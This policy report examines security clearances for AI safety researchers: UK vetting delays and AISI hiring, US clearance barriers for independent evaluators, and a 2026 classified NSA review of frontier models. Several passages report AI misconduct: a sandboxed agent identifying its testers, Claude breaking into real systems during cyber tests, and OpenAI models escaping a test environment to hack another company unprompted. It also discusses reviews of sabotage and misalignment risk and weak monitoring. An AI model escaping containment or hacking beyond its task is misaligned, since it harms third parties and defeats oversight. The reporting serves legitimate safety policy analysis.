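UK Security Vetting, the Cabinet Office unit that processes clearances, was missing its targets by a wide margin shortly before the Taskforce began. It aimed to finish 85 per cent of CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85 per cent of DV cases within 95. In April 2022 it finished only 7 per cent of DV cases on time, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). That September it finished 15 per cent of CTC and SC cases on time, its lowest rate for those levels.

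Requests for DV had risen by 57 per cent in 2021-22, as hiring recovered from the pandemic. The unit had 877 staff in November 2022 but estimated it needed 1,145. Its old computer system kept failing, and an attempt to replace it had ended with a £2.5 million write-off. Some applicants gave up and took other jobs.

The unit recovered partly by postponing checks on people who already held clearances. From July 2022 it extended DV clearances due for renewal by a year, except in high-risk cases, and put new applications first. The average wait for a first DV fell from 177 days in April 2022 to 98 in November, while the average wait for a renewal rose from 190 days to 255. Officials accepted that delaying renewals carried some security risk.

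The government no longer publishes average waits. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in November 2025 that the unit had completed its recovery programme in April 2024 and was meeting all its targets (Parallel Parliament, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, 2025). When an MP asked for the average time at each level, he gave no figures and said that the government does not otherwise comment on security matters (Parallel Parliament, *Vetting*, 2025). He also gave no figure when asked in April 2026 for the longest wait (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026).

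If the old targets still apply, at least 85 per cent of Security Checks now take no more than 25 days, whereas American contractors wait an average of 197 days for a Secret clearance. But officials review the targets regularly and may have relaxed them. The remaining cases could take much longer, and they probably include many applicants with complicated foreign ties.

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would grow by only about 13 per cent during a 25-day Security Check, but by nearly 60 per cent during a 95-day Developed Vetting (DV) process. The residence rules delay newcomers far more. A researcher who moves from San Francisco to London would usually have to live in Britain for two years before she could get a Security Check, and for ten before she could get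 DV.

### Who needs a clearance at the institute

The institute tells applicants that vetting requirements vary by role and that some roles need none. In a 2026 advertisement, even its cyber team, which tests how well models can hack, required only the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) before appointment, though it strongly preferred people eligible for a Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) (*Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*). Some jobs on the team may require further vetting.

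Other posts do need a Security Check. The AI Security Institute's July 2026 job advertisement, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, made appointment conditional on one. The institute offered to sponsor the successful candidate, who would normally need to have lived in Britain for the past five years, rather than the two years stated on its careers page. The engineer would help protect the institute's models and data, sometimes from the models it tests. In April 2026 the institute reported that an AI agent inside a sealed test environment had identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed part of its research history.

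The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* post required a Security Check and a willingness to undergo, if necessary, Developed Vetting (DV), the highest ordinary level of clearance.

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for two leaders of equal rank. Its advertisement, *Director AISI*, required a Security Check before appointment, although the director would lead the institute's dealings with the national security community. According to MI6's *Vetting*, everyone in the British intelligence agencies goes through Developed Vetting (DV), which is a higher clearance. The government could still put the director through DV after appointment.

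The institute opens its technical posts to almost all nationalities and sponsors visas. Other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*, the job advert for the second leadership post, offered foreigners who did not meet those rules another route, but warned that it could delay their start. In the United States, clearances are almost always limited to citizens, so an agency could not give many of the same people classified work.

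Whether someone can start before being cleared depends on the post. A researcher whose job needs no vetting can start after the baseline checks. If a task later involves SECRET material, the security team can, in exceptional cases, authorise supervised access in writing. The director could not take up the post without a Security Check. The institute's careers page gives no general rule on whether people awaiting clearance can do unclassified work.

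### Why it could hire so fast

Sunak's support helped the Taskforce. He announced that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised it deep access to their models, and he let Ollie Ilott, who ran his domestic private office, leave to become its director. Hogarth praised Ilott's "General Groves" energy. The comparison fits the pace of recruitment better than the vetting, because there is no public sign that anyone overruled security staff for the Taskforce as Groves did for Oppenheimer.

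The Taskforce recruited people from AI laboratories and universities who already knew how to test models. Some did not have to leave their jobs. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, came on secondment. The Taskforce also partnered with outside groups such as ARC Evals, which had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could draw on experienced evaluators before it had hired many of its own.

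Pay probably mattered more for the institute's later growth. In July 2026 it offered most engineers between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top of that range, a "technical talent allowance" of £70,395 nearly doubled the civil service base salary. The chief research officer's post paid at least £230,000, while the director's range started at £100,000. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute still paid less than private companies.

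The institute also got permission to fill certain kinds of post without a fully open competition. In 2024 it told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, that AI companies normally took a week to get a candidate from application to first day. The Commission agreed to the exception, provided that the institute held several technical and behavioural interviews and reported each appointment. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes this as a pilot that other organisations have since adopted. Its *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists one person hired this way, a head of testing appointed for 24 months. The scheme began too late to explain the hiring of 2023.

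Placing the Taskforce in a civilian department seems to be the best explanation for how its researchers got past the vetting system. Quick clearances are unlikely to be the reason, because the Taskforce hired fastest between June and October 2023, when UK Security Vetting was still recovering. Departments could ask for priority on up to 3 per cent of their requests, which may have helped a few early recruits. If Sunak had put the team inside GCHQ, every member would have needed DV, and the ten-year residence rule would have excluded most people arriving from American laboratories.

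This arrangement prevents many of the institute's researchers from seeing the most sensitive intelligence. It may also make it hard for them to work with people who can. Even officials who only work alongside colleagues with access to top-secret material need DV themselves, according to The Times' *What is developed vetting?* (2026).

### Working with GCHQ, the NCSC and the defence laboratory

Most of the public evidence of cooperation concerns the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps British organisations defend their networks. The institute measures how quickly AI models are improving at cyberattacks, and the NCSC uses its standing with businesses to advise them on how to respond.

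In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute reported continued improvement on "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The Decoder reported that the institute and the NCSC also published joint advice on how defenders could prepare for such models and use them.

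The institute's standing made this test possible, because Anthropic had released the model to only about 50 companies and most independent researchers could not try it. It is much less clear that access to the security services affected the result. Such exercises and simulated attacks require no secret information, and the institute does not appear to have said in any published evaluation that intelligence changed a finding. If GCHQ told the testers which techniques hostile states were using, for example, they could have built a more realistic test, but they would probably have had to keep that part secret.

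The role of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, is even harder to judge. When ministers renamed the institute in 2025, they said it would work with the laboratory to assess the risks of frontier AI, but they did not describe any particular test. The laboratory would be a natural partner on chemical and biological weapons, because its scientists know more about the threat than the institute's staff, whose expertise is in the models.

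There is better evidence that the Prime Minister listens to the institute. Until the end of September 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, and she remains the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In late November the institute's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The next day Burnham read MPs a passage warning that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

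Political influence could disappear with a change of prime minister, though the institute has so far survived two. Its access to models is also insecure because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it has no legal power to make companies share them and depends on their goodwill. An intelligence agency that relied on the institute's tests would therefore be relying on the companies too.

The government has not published how much the agencies rely on the institute, how many of its staff hold DV, what intelligence they receive or whether their work has ever changed an agency's assessment. In 2026 the government advertised for leaders who could advise the national security community on sensitive matters, but the advertisements did not describe what the agencies did with such advice. GCHQ might treat the institute as its main source of judgement on new models, or it might run its own classified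 tests and read the institute's reports only for comparison. Either would be consistent with the joint advice and the seat on the advisory board.

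## Why most independent safety researchers have no clearance

Researchers who left nonprofits for Britain's AI taskforce in 2023 gained an employer that could give them classified work. Most of their former colleagues have no such employer. A safety researcher in California may be a US citizen with a spotless record and still be unable to start the clearance process, because no agency has requested a clearance for her.

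The US government does not publish a list of clearance holders, so outsiders cannot count the cleared people at any research group. Some independent researchers probably still have eligibility from an earlier job, as the invented Joan Petrie does. The claim that most have no clearance is a fairly safe inference from the rules and from where they work.

### METR, Redwood and Apollo compared with RAND

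METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures what AI models can do without human help and reviews AI companies' claims about risk. Redwood Research, also in Berkeley, studies how to keep control of a model that may be working against its users. Apollo Research began in London in 2023 and tests models for deception. All three grew through philanthropic funding and agreements with AI companies, and their best-known work uses no classified information.

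RAND grew through government contracts. It began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit two years later. It now runs several federally funded research and development centres, which are private bodies that do long-term research for particular agencies. Federal rules give these centres more access to government data, including sensitive data, than ordinary contractors get. In return, they must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with companies for other federal work.

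When RAND hires an AI researcher, it can sponsor her for a clearance under a contract it already holds and give her an approved room for reading classified material. A nonprofit with no classified contract has to win one before it can do the same. LawAI names both RAND and Redwood among the outside organisations with expertise the government would need in an AI crisis. An agency with a classified problem could turn to RAND much sooner, even if Redwood's staff knew more about the model involved.

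RAND gives up some freedom for this access, since its sponsors pay for the research and help choose the questions. An evaluator funded by donations can pursue a question no agency wants answered, but only if a company lets it investigate.

### Finding a sponsor

An agency that could sponsor a facility clearance will usually look first at organisations that already have one. LawAI considered whether agencies could redirect their existing technology contracts during an AI crisis. It examined a government-wide contract that covers AI and includes vendors such as IBM, and judged that the work seemed aimed more at modernising agencies' computer systems than at providing the skills a crisis would demand.

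A new contract could bring in a group like METR, but under ordinary procurement rules an agency can take up to two years to choose a vendor. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold in those two years (2^(24/3.6) ≈ 100). Congress has let a few agencies, including the Pentagon and the Energy Department, make more flexible research agreements, including with nonprofits. According to LawAI, the Commerce Department lacks this power, so CAISI, the agency whose work is most like that of the independent evaluators, cannot use it.

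A researcher can also get around her employer's lack of a facility clearance by becoming a temporary official. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a nonprofit can lend someone to an agency and share the cost, though a for-profit company cannot. An agency can also appoint her as an expert or consultant, as long as she does not do work its regular employees already do. LawAI found that even these faster routes routinely take three to six months. She would then advise the agency, but she would have to read classified papers in its rooms and could not discuss them with her colleagues at the nonprofit.

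People who have held a clearance keep an advantage for a while, but a contractor's employee needs a new one after more than 24 months without access to classified information. Petrie left her defence contractor last year, so an agency has perhaps a year left to use her existing eligibility. Even then the transfer may be slow, because contractors' clearances can be harder to move between agencies than those of federal employees, according to one expert who spoke to LawAI.

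### Foreign citizens and foreign money

Citizenship requirements probably exclude more AI researchers than problems in their records do. LawAI says non-citizens are a significant portion of the AI experts in America. An agency can give them limited access instead of a clearance, but the federal rules for contractors cap that access at Secret and exclude intelligence, nuclear weapons data and anything the government has not approved for release to the person's own country.

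A British evaluator in Berkeley might therefore get permission to read one Secret report on a software flaw, but not the intelligence on who was exploiting it or the correct answers to a test of weapon design. A green card would not help, because she could enter the ordinary clearance process only after becoming a citizen. Permanent residents can usually apply for citizenship after five years, but her file would still include her family in Britain.

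Some proposals would extend vetting to researchers who don't seek access to government secrets. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that American AI companies are easy targets for Chinese spies and that people working on the highest-risk models should need federal vetting and a clearance. If the usual citizenship rule applied, this would shut many foreign researchers out of the companies as well as out of government, and an outside evaluator might need a clearance just to test a commercial model. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, favour vetting based on risk, so that companies can keep recruiting the best researchers from abroad. Their approach seems better suited to a field with so many foreign experts, though someone would have to judge thousands of individual cases.

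US citizens also have foreign ties to explain, such as co-authors in London, Toronto and Beijing, and investigators have to check even the harmless ones. Reviewers considering a facility clearance also ask about the organisation's foreign owners, directors, contracts and income. A nonprofit has no shareholders, but one large foreign donor could have as much influence as a shareholder. The government can accept some foreign influence if the organisation agrees to safeguards, such as keeping a foreign director away from classified work. Apollo's London office is ineligible because a cleared organisation has to be on US territory.

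### Past drug use

Most American states have legalised marijuana for at least some purposes, and a few have legalised certain psychedelics. A researcher in San Francisco who has used marijuana openly under state law may still have to explain it to a federal investigator. Experts told LawAI that some agencies tolerate almost no past drug use, while others disregard use from several years ago. Agencies may be able to make an exception for someone they badly need, but they seem to have no consistent standards for doing so, and the extra step probably adds time.

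The Pentagon's 98 per cent approval rate counts only people who applied, so it omits anyone who was put off applying. Someone who expects trouble over drug use or relatives abroad, and who already has an interesting job, may turn down an offer of sponsorship. LawAI's interviews are better evidence of this than the official statistics, but they cover only what particular experts have seen and are no basis for estimating how many researchers stay away.

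### Shares in AI companies

Many AI researchers have worked for a company that paid them partly in shares. Owning shares can prevent a researcher from doing the government job that would justify a clearance, though it does not by itself count against getting one. Federal criminal law bars officials from taking a substantial part in any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse or outside employer. The potential conflict begins when an employee receives shares or options, even if she cannot sell them yet.

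Suppose a former OpenAI engineer now works at a safety nonprofit and has kept her shares. An agency appoints her for two months to judge whether OpenAI's next model is too dangerous to release. Her answer could affect the shares' value, so she would have to sell them, get a waiver or leave the question to someone else. Few people would sell a large holding for two months' work. She would have the same problem if her husband owned the shares.

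The rules are looser for a "special government employee", whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. She can keep drawing a salary from her usual employer and has more freedom to earn money from teaching and writing, but she still cannot work on matters that affect her shares. These personal rules generally do not cover contractors' staff, though agencies must watch for conflicts involving the contractor itself. The same engineer might therefore be able to assess the model as a contractor's employee but not as a temporary official, which is hard to defend if the rules are meant to keep her judgement honest.

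Some restrictions last after the job ends. A former official is permanently barred from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter, such as a research programme, in which she took a substantial part. LawAI reports that lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology interpret this cautiously and tell staff that if they are seriously involved in a matter for the government, they won't be able to work on it when they return. That could be a serious loss for an academic whose government work was on her own research subject.

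### Suspicion of effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of its members think AI could cause a catastrophe, and its donors have paid for much of the independent research on AI safety. Some journalists and campaigners in Washington therefore see safety groups as a lobby.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical skills in government offices and think tanks. Horizon began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder run by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, and received $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, another of the couple's organisations. Some of its fellows had worked on controls on advanced chip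 exports to China, a policy that many effective altruists support. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen fellows for ideology, and leaves their work entirely to their host offices. It also said that its donors and fellows come from across the political spectrum. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows have published criticisms of the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

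The Examiner shows who paid for the fellowships, but it has much less evidence that the money changed a policy. One Republican senator introduced a bill on chip exports the same year his office hosted a fellow, and the office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write it. Stretton still has a point, because officials who take a free expert from an outside group should know who pays the expert and what the funder wants. The same applies to an expert on loan from a company that sells AI models.

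Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI's dangers. An evaluator that reports a frightening result may therefore face a newer suspicion that it is helping Anthropic against its rivals.

RAND has a long record of classified work, but that has not protected it from these suspicions. The Washington Examiner's article calls RAND's president, Jason Matheny, a "luminary" of effective altruism and says he once sat on Horizon's advisory board. It also reports that Matheny told a RAND meeting in October 2023 that the organisation's analyses had informed new export controls. The government still relies on RAND, whose researchers wrote its 2026 guide for clearance applicants. Horizon and the safety nonprofits have no comparable record to set against the criticism.

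Suspicion of effective altruism harms researchers before adjudication, when officials decide whom to sponsor or invite. The adjudicative guidelines don't mention effective altruism, and giving money to a lawful cause is no reason to refuse a clearance. An applicant who fails adjudication can appeal, but a researcher whom officials avoid has no decision to appeal and may never learn the reason.

### Collin Burns and the leadership of CAISI

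The brief appointment of former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns to lead CAISI in April 2026 is well documented, but officials and reporters describe it differently. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who said the Commerce Department had picked Burns, then chose former Energy Department official Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the entry process. The department thanked Burns and said it had decided to move in a different direction. According to MeriTalk's summary, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) also attributes his removal to those ties.

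The department has not confirmed that reason, but it is plausible because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk only weeks earlier. None of these accounts mentions a problem in Burns's background investigation. Around the time the White House rejected Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, the NSA was using the company's most powerful model, Mythos Preview, according to an Axios report cited by Mitchell.

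The case is weaker evidence about independent researchers, because Burns came from a company in an open dispute with the government. Someone from METR or Redwood might have faced fewer objections. But many people at such groups have worked at an AI company, and Burns's removal gives them a reason to hesitate before relocating for a government job.

Fall resigned in July, after about three months. By November CAISI, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent leader. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Such turnover makes trusted standing hard to build, because a researcher who impressed one director in May would have had to start again with another in August.

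### Why some researchers prefer to stay outside

Many researchers choose not to seek a clearance mainly because it would limit what they can publish for the rest of their lives. A researcher who criticises a government decision after reading the secret evidence for it may be unable to say what is wrong with that evidence. If she keeps quiet, colleagues may assume she agrees with the decision.

CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, stopped publishing its evaluations in 2026, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might change or mute the centre's findings to suit the AI industry. Others thought being closer to the White House could bring the centre more attention and money. A researcher choosing between CAISI and a nonprofit in November could expect to publish her results only at the nonprofit.

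METR's staff cannot object to confidentiality in general, because METR already signs agreements that let AI companies remove confidential facts from its reports. But METR can negotiate the terms with each company and decline the work if they are bad. An individual cannot negotiate the government's standard nondisclosure agreement, and breaking it can lead to prison, whereas breaking a company's agreement would more likely lead to a lawsuit.

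Researchers also worry that a clearance would make others trust them less. Much of an independent evaluator's value comes from readers' belief that she would report a danger even if it embarrassed someone powerful. Once she has a clearance, readers may wonder what she is leaving out, and she cannot tell them. A group could limit this problem by having only a few cleared staff and keeping the rest free to publish, though the two groups would then have to be careful about what they discuss with each other.

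### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are a good test of how much a lack of clearance matters, because they rely on evidence that is confidential to Anthropic rather than classified by the state. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and published an appendix explaining how its review had changed between them.

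The October 2026 review concerned misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and training. Examples that Anthropic left out of its public report led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same verdict but trusted the monitoring too much.

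Access had made the review more accurate, but that access was narrow. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could test its reasoning but could not check the underlying records for anything the company had missed or left out. They were also unsure whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. It made no cuts, and METR kept all its conclusions, but readers have to take METR's word for that.

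METR had better terms for a second review two weeks later, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other internal data, and METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing parts. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The two reviews covered different risks, so it is hard to say how much of this sharper disagreement came from the extra data.

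Giving outsiders access can help even before they read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. The following month, staff gathering transcripts for METR noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR did not discover the fourth break-in, but without its request Anthropic might not have looked at those transcripts until much later.

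METR also used this approach in the pilot exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the exercise, which examined the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. An evaluator that sees several companies can compare them, which a company's own safety staff can rarely do.

This work has also led officials in Washington to listen to METR. On 30 September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, testified to a Senate homeland security subcommittee about AI agents that had caused security incidents. He told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had actually done (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A witness at a public hearing needs no clearance. Officials wanted METR's advice, which is part of what trusted standing provides, but they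 could not share classified information with an uncleared witness.

### Questions that company records cannot answer

Whether the missing clearance matters depends on who holds the evidence.

| Question | Who holds the evidence | Would a clearance help? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a model deceive its developer or evade monitoring? | The developer | Very little |
| Is AI speeding up a company's own research? | The developer | Very little |
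| Can a model help to design a nuclear weapon? | The Energy Department and its laboratories | Yes, it is essential |
| Is a foreign state using a model to attack power grids? | Intelligence agencies, and the developer if the model runs on its servers | Yes, but company records may be needed too |
| What did the government's secret tests of a model find? | The agencies that ran them | Yes, with a need to know |

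For the first two questions, a security clearance would be a poor substitute for the access METR already has. A Top Secret clearance gives an intelligence analyst no right to read Anthropic's transcripts. Independent researchers who mainly study misalignment can therefore do much of their most important work without government secrets, as long as companies keep giving them access. Depending on companies is a serious weakness, because a company can end the arrangement or offer worse terms after an unwelcome review, and it chooses which records to hand over unless the agreement specifies them.

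The other three questions are mostly about misuse, and access to a company's information can answer them only in part. If METR found in Anthropic's records that someone had asked Claude a series of odd questions about electrical substations, it could establish what Claude had answered and whether the safeguards had worked. But an intelligence agency might know that the account belonged to a foreign military unit, or that the unit already had a better method. Without that knowledge, METR could not tell whether Claude had made an attack more likely.

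Some organisations will get early access to frontier models as "trusted partners" in the government's 2026 review, but that status is not a security clearance. LawAI proposes a reserve of experts vetted in advance, which could give a few independent researchers both early access and a clearance. For now, Anthropic can show METR its own confidential records, but not the classified findings of the weapons experts who tested Claude.

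## The classified review of frontier models set up in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and their developers can then choose to give the government early access. Because of the order, federal agencies suddenly needed people who understand frontier AI, but most of those people cannot see how the government judges a model because the test is classified.

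### From the benchmark to the trusted partners

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the Treasury secretary, the director of the NSA (acting for the Pentagon) and the director of CISA (acting for Homeland Security) to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes covered. They consult White House advisers on cybersecurity and science, and NIST, the parent agency of CAISI. According to Horizon, Treasury had little to do with AI policy until April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks the same day.

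The NSA director alone decides whether a model is covered, after consulting other officials. The rest of the process is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners. These organisations get early access so that they can strengthen their defences, especially in critical infrastructure such as power and banking. The order does not set how long they have the model before the public does.

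An earlier draft allowed 90 days. In May, a few hours before the planned ceremony, Trump refused to sign it because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, and Just Security, a legal affairs site, argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute. Developers can decline to join the programme but have no say over the designation, as Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, noted. The NSA can test any model already on sale, so a developer who stays out may still find that its model is covered. The order attaches no penalty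 to the designation, so on paper it has little effect. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could instead miss important models if major developers declined to take part or if officials drew the criteria too narrowly.

### Seven unpublished pages

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework for voluntary access. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said they met the deadline, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the finished framework with a group of companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that they did not plan to publish it, so companies that had not been invited could not read the rules.

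Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall. Companies have to keep a model in a high-security environment during the review, limit which employees can use it and log who does. Officials encouraged them to submit versions close to the ones they would release. This makes the test more realistic but leaves developers little time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

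People in the industry told Semafor that some companies that missed the briefing may stay out of the review because they know too little about it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over government power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know the review's legal authority and who the trusted partners were. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) supports rigorous testing but objects that officials are choosing who gets a powerful technology without oversight from Congress or outside experts.

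On 30 October the government refused to release any records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the government had reached an agreement with the group only weeks earlier. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government's index of withheld records lists 30, totalling 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July, and another is a draft of the executive order. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

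The first of the 28 messages dates from 25 June, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they had a finished framework. Officials withheld the names, saying these came from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House's cyber office. Trusted partners therefore seem to be largely the developers' customers. That would suit a bank or a security firm better than a nonprofit evaluator, which may buy very little from the companies it studies.

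The government withheld the framework partly on national-security grounds, warning that disclosure could cause "grave damage". That wording matches none of the three classification levels, so the document's level is unclear from it. It is also unclear how officials could discuss the framework with company staff in August if it was classified. Perhaps everyone present had a clearance or a one-day read-in. If they saw an unclassified version instead, officials could presumably publish it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

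### What people without clearances cannot check

An engineer who helped build a model that the NSA has designated may not know how far above the threshold it scored or which skill put it there. If her company removed some hacking material from the next model's training data, she could not predict whether that model would fall below the threshold. Under the order, officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they might tell her, but she cannot require them to. The order sets out no appeal, and its closing provisions rule out any right that a company could enforce against the government in court.

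An independent evaluator knows even less. She can run published hacking tests on a model once it is on sale, but she cannot find out whether the secret benchmark would give a similar result. As with the nuclear tests of Claude, nobody outside would notice if the testers had set up a task badly.

A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that the NSA could err in either direction. It might designate a harmless model, which would delay the developer and tie up government staff, or pass a dangerous one, which would then reach the public without the safeguards it needed. Outsiders are less likely to notice the second error, because a developer whose model falls below the threshold simply releases it.

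Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from training their models on its questions and foreign hackers from learning from it which techniques worry the NSA. These are good reasons to hide the questions, but weaker reasons to hide the threshold at which a model is covered. Officials could say, for example, that a model is covered if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Researchers could then debate that threshold without attackers learning how to carry out such a break-in.

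### Cleared seven months after the review

Suppose a company gives the government a covered model on 4 January 2027, and an agency sponsors an outside expert that day to help judge it. The government's 30-day review ends on 3 February. If her Top Secret clearance takes 243 days, the average for contractors, she receives it on 4 September, seven months after the review ends. She would still have been five months late under the 90-day review in the draft that Trump rejected. To have her clearance when the model arrived, she would have needed a sponsor by 6 May 2026, four weeks before the order existed.

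The agencies had 60 days to develop the classified benchmark, but an expert they sponsored on the day Trump signed the order would, on average, get her clearance on 31 January 2027. Almost everyone who built the benchmark must therefore have already held a clearance, unless officials made exceptions. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained to Politico in June that there had been "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work", according to PYMNTS.

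Faster vetting would not solve the problem. Even if the government met its own target of 75 days for the whole process, the expert would be cleared six weeks after the review ended. An interim clearance might arrive in 24 days, which would leave her six days to study the model, but only if the NSA accepted an interim clearance for the benchmark.

Agencies therefore need to clear experts before they have a particular model to show them. In a companion memorandum signed on 5 June, Trump ordered the creation of a reserve of vetted outside experts for this kind of need. He also asked the NSA's AI Security Center to work with willing companies on securing their technology, which Horizon notes could include help with vetting staff. That might bring more company employees into the discussion, but it would not help researchers who work elsewhere.

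### Whether the NSA should lead

The NSA has more technical experts on cyberattacks than almost any other part of the government. Its director also heads US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, and oversees the security of classified networks. The agency's analysts can compare a model's abilities with what foreign hackers already do and with software flaws that have not been made public. A test that used such flaws would be more realistic than a published one, but only an organisation that already handles those secrets could run it safely.

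The alternatives are also weak now. Horizon reports that CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director by June. CAISI, which had tested models for Commerce before the order, got only a consulting role through its parent agency and has had trouble keeping a leader. An administration in a hurry had good reason to choose an agency with cleared staff and secure computers.

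However, the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and a model that finds new flaws could help it do so. The agency might prefer to keep some of those flaws open, while a bank or hospital would want them fixed at once. There is no evidence that this has affected a designation, but outsiders would have no way to tell. The problem is worse because the NSA both sets the threshold and applies it, so a mistaken standard could go uncorrected.

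The reviewers also need expertise beyond cyberattacks. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network, although nobody had told them to. A benchmark of how well a model hacks on request may show little about whether it will hack unasked. Researchers at groups such as METR and Redwood study that question, but most of them probably lack the clearances to advise on the benchmark.

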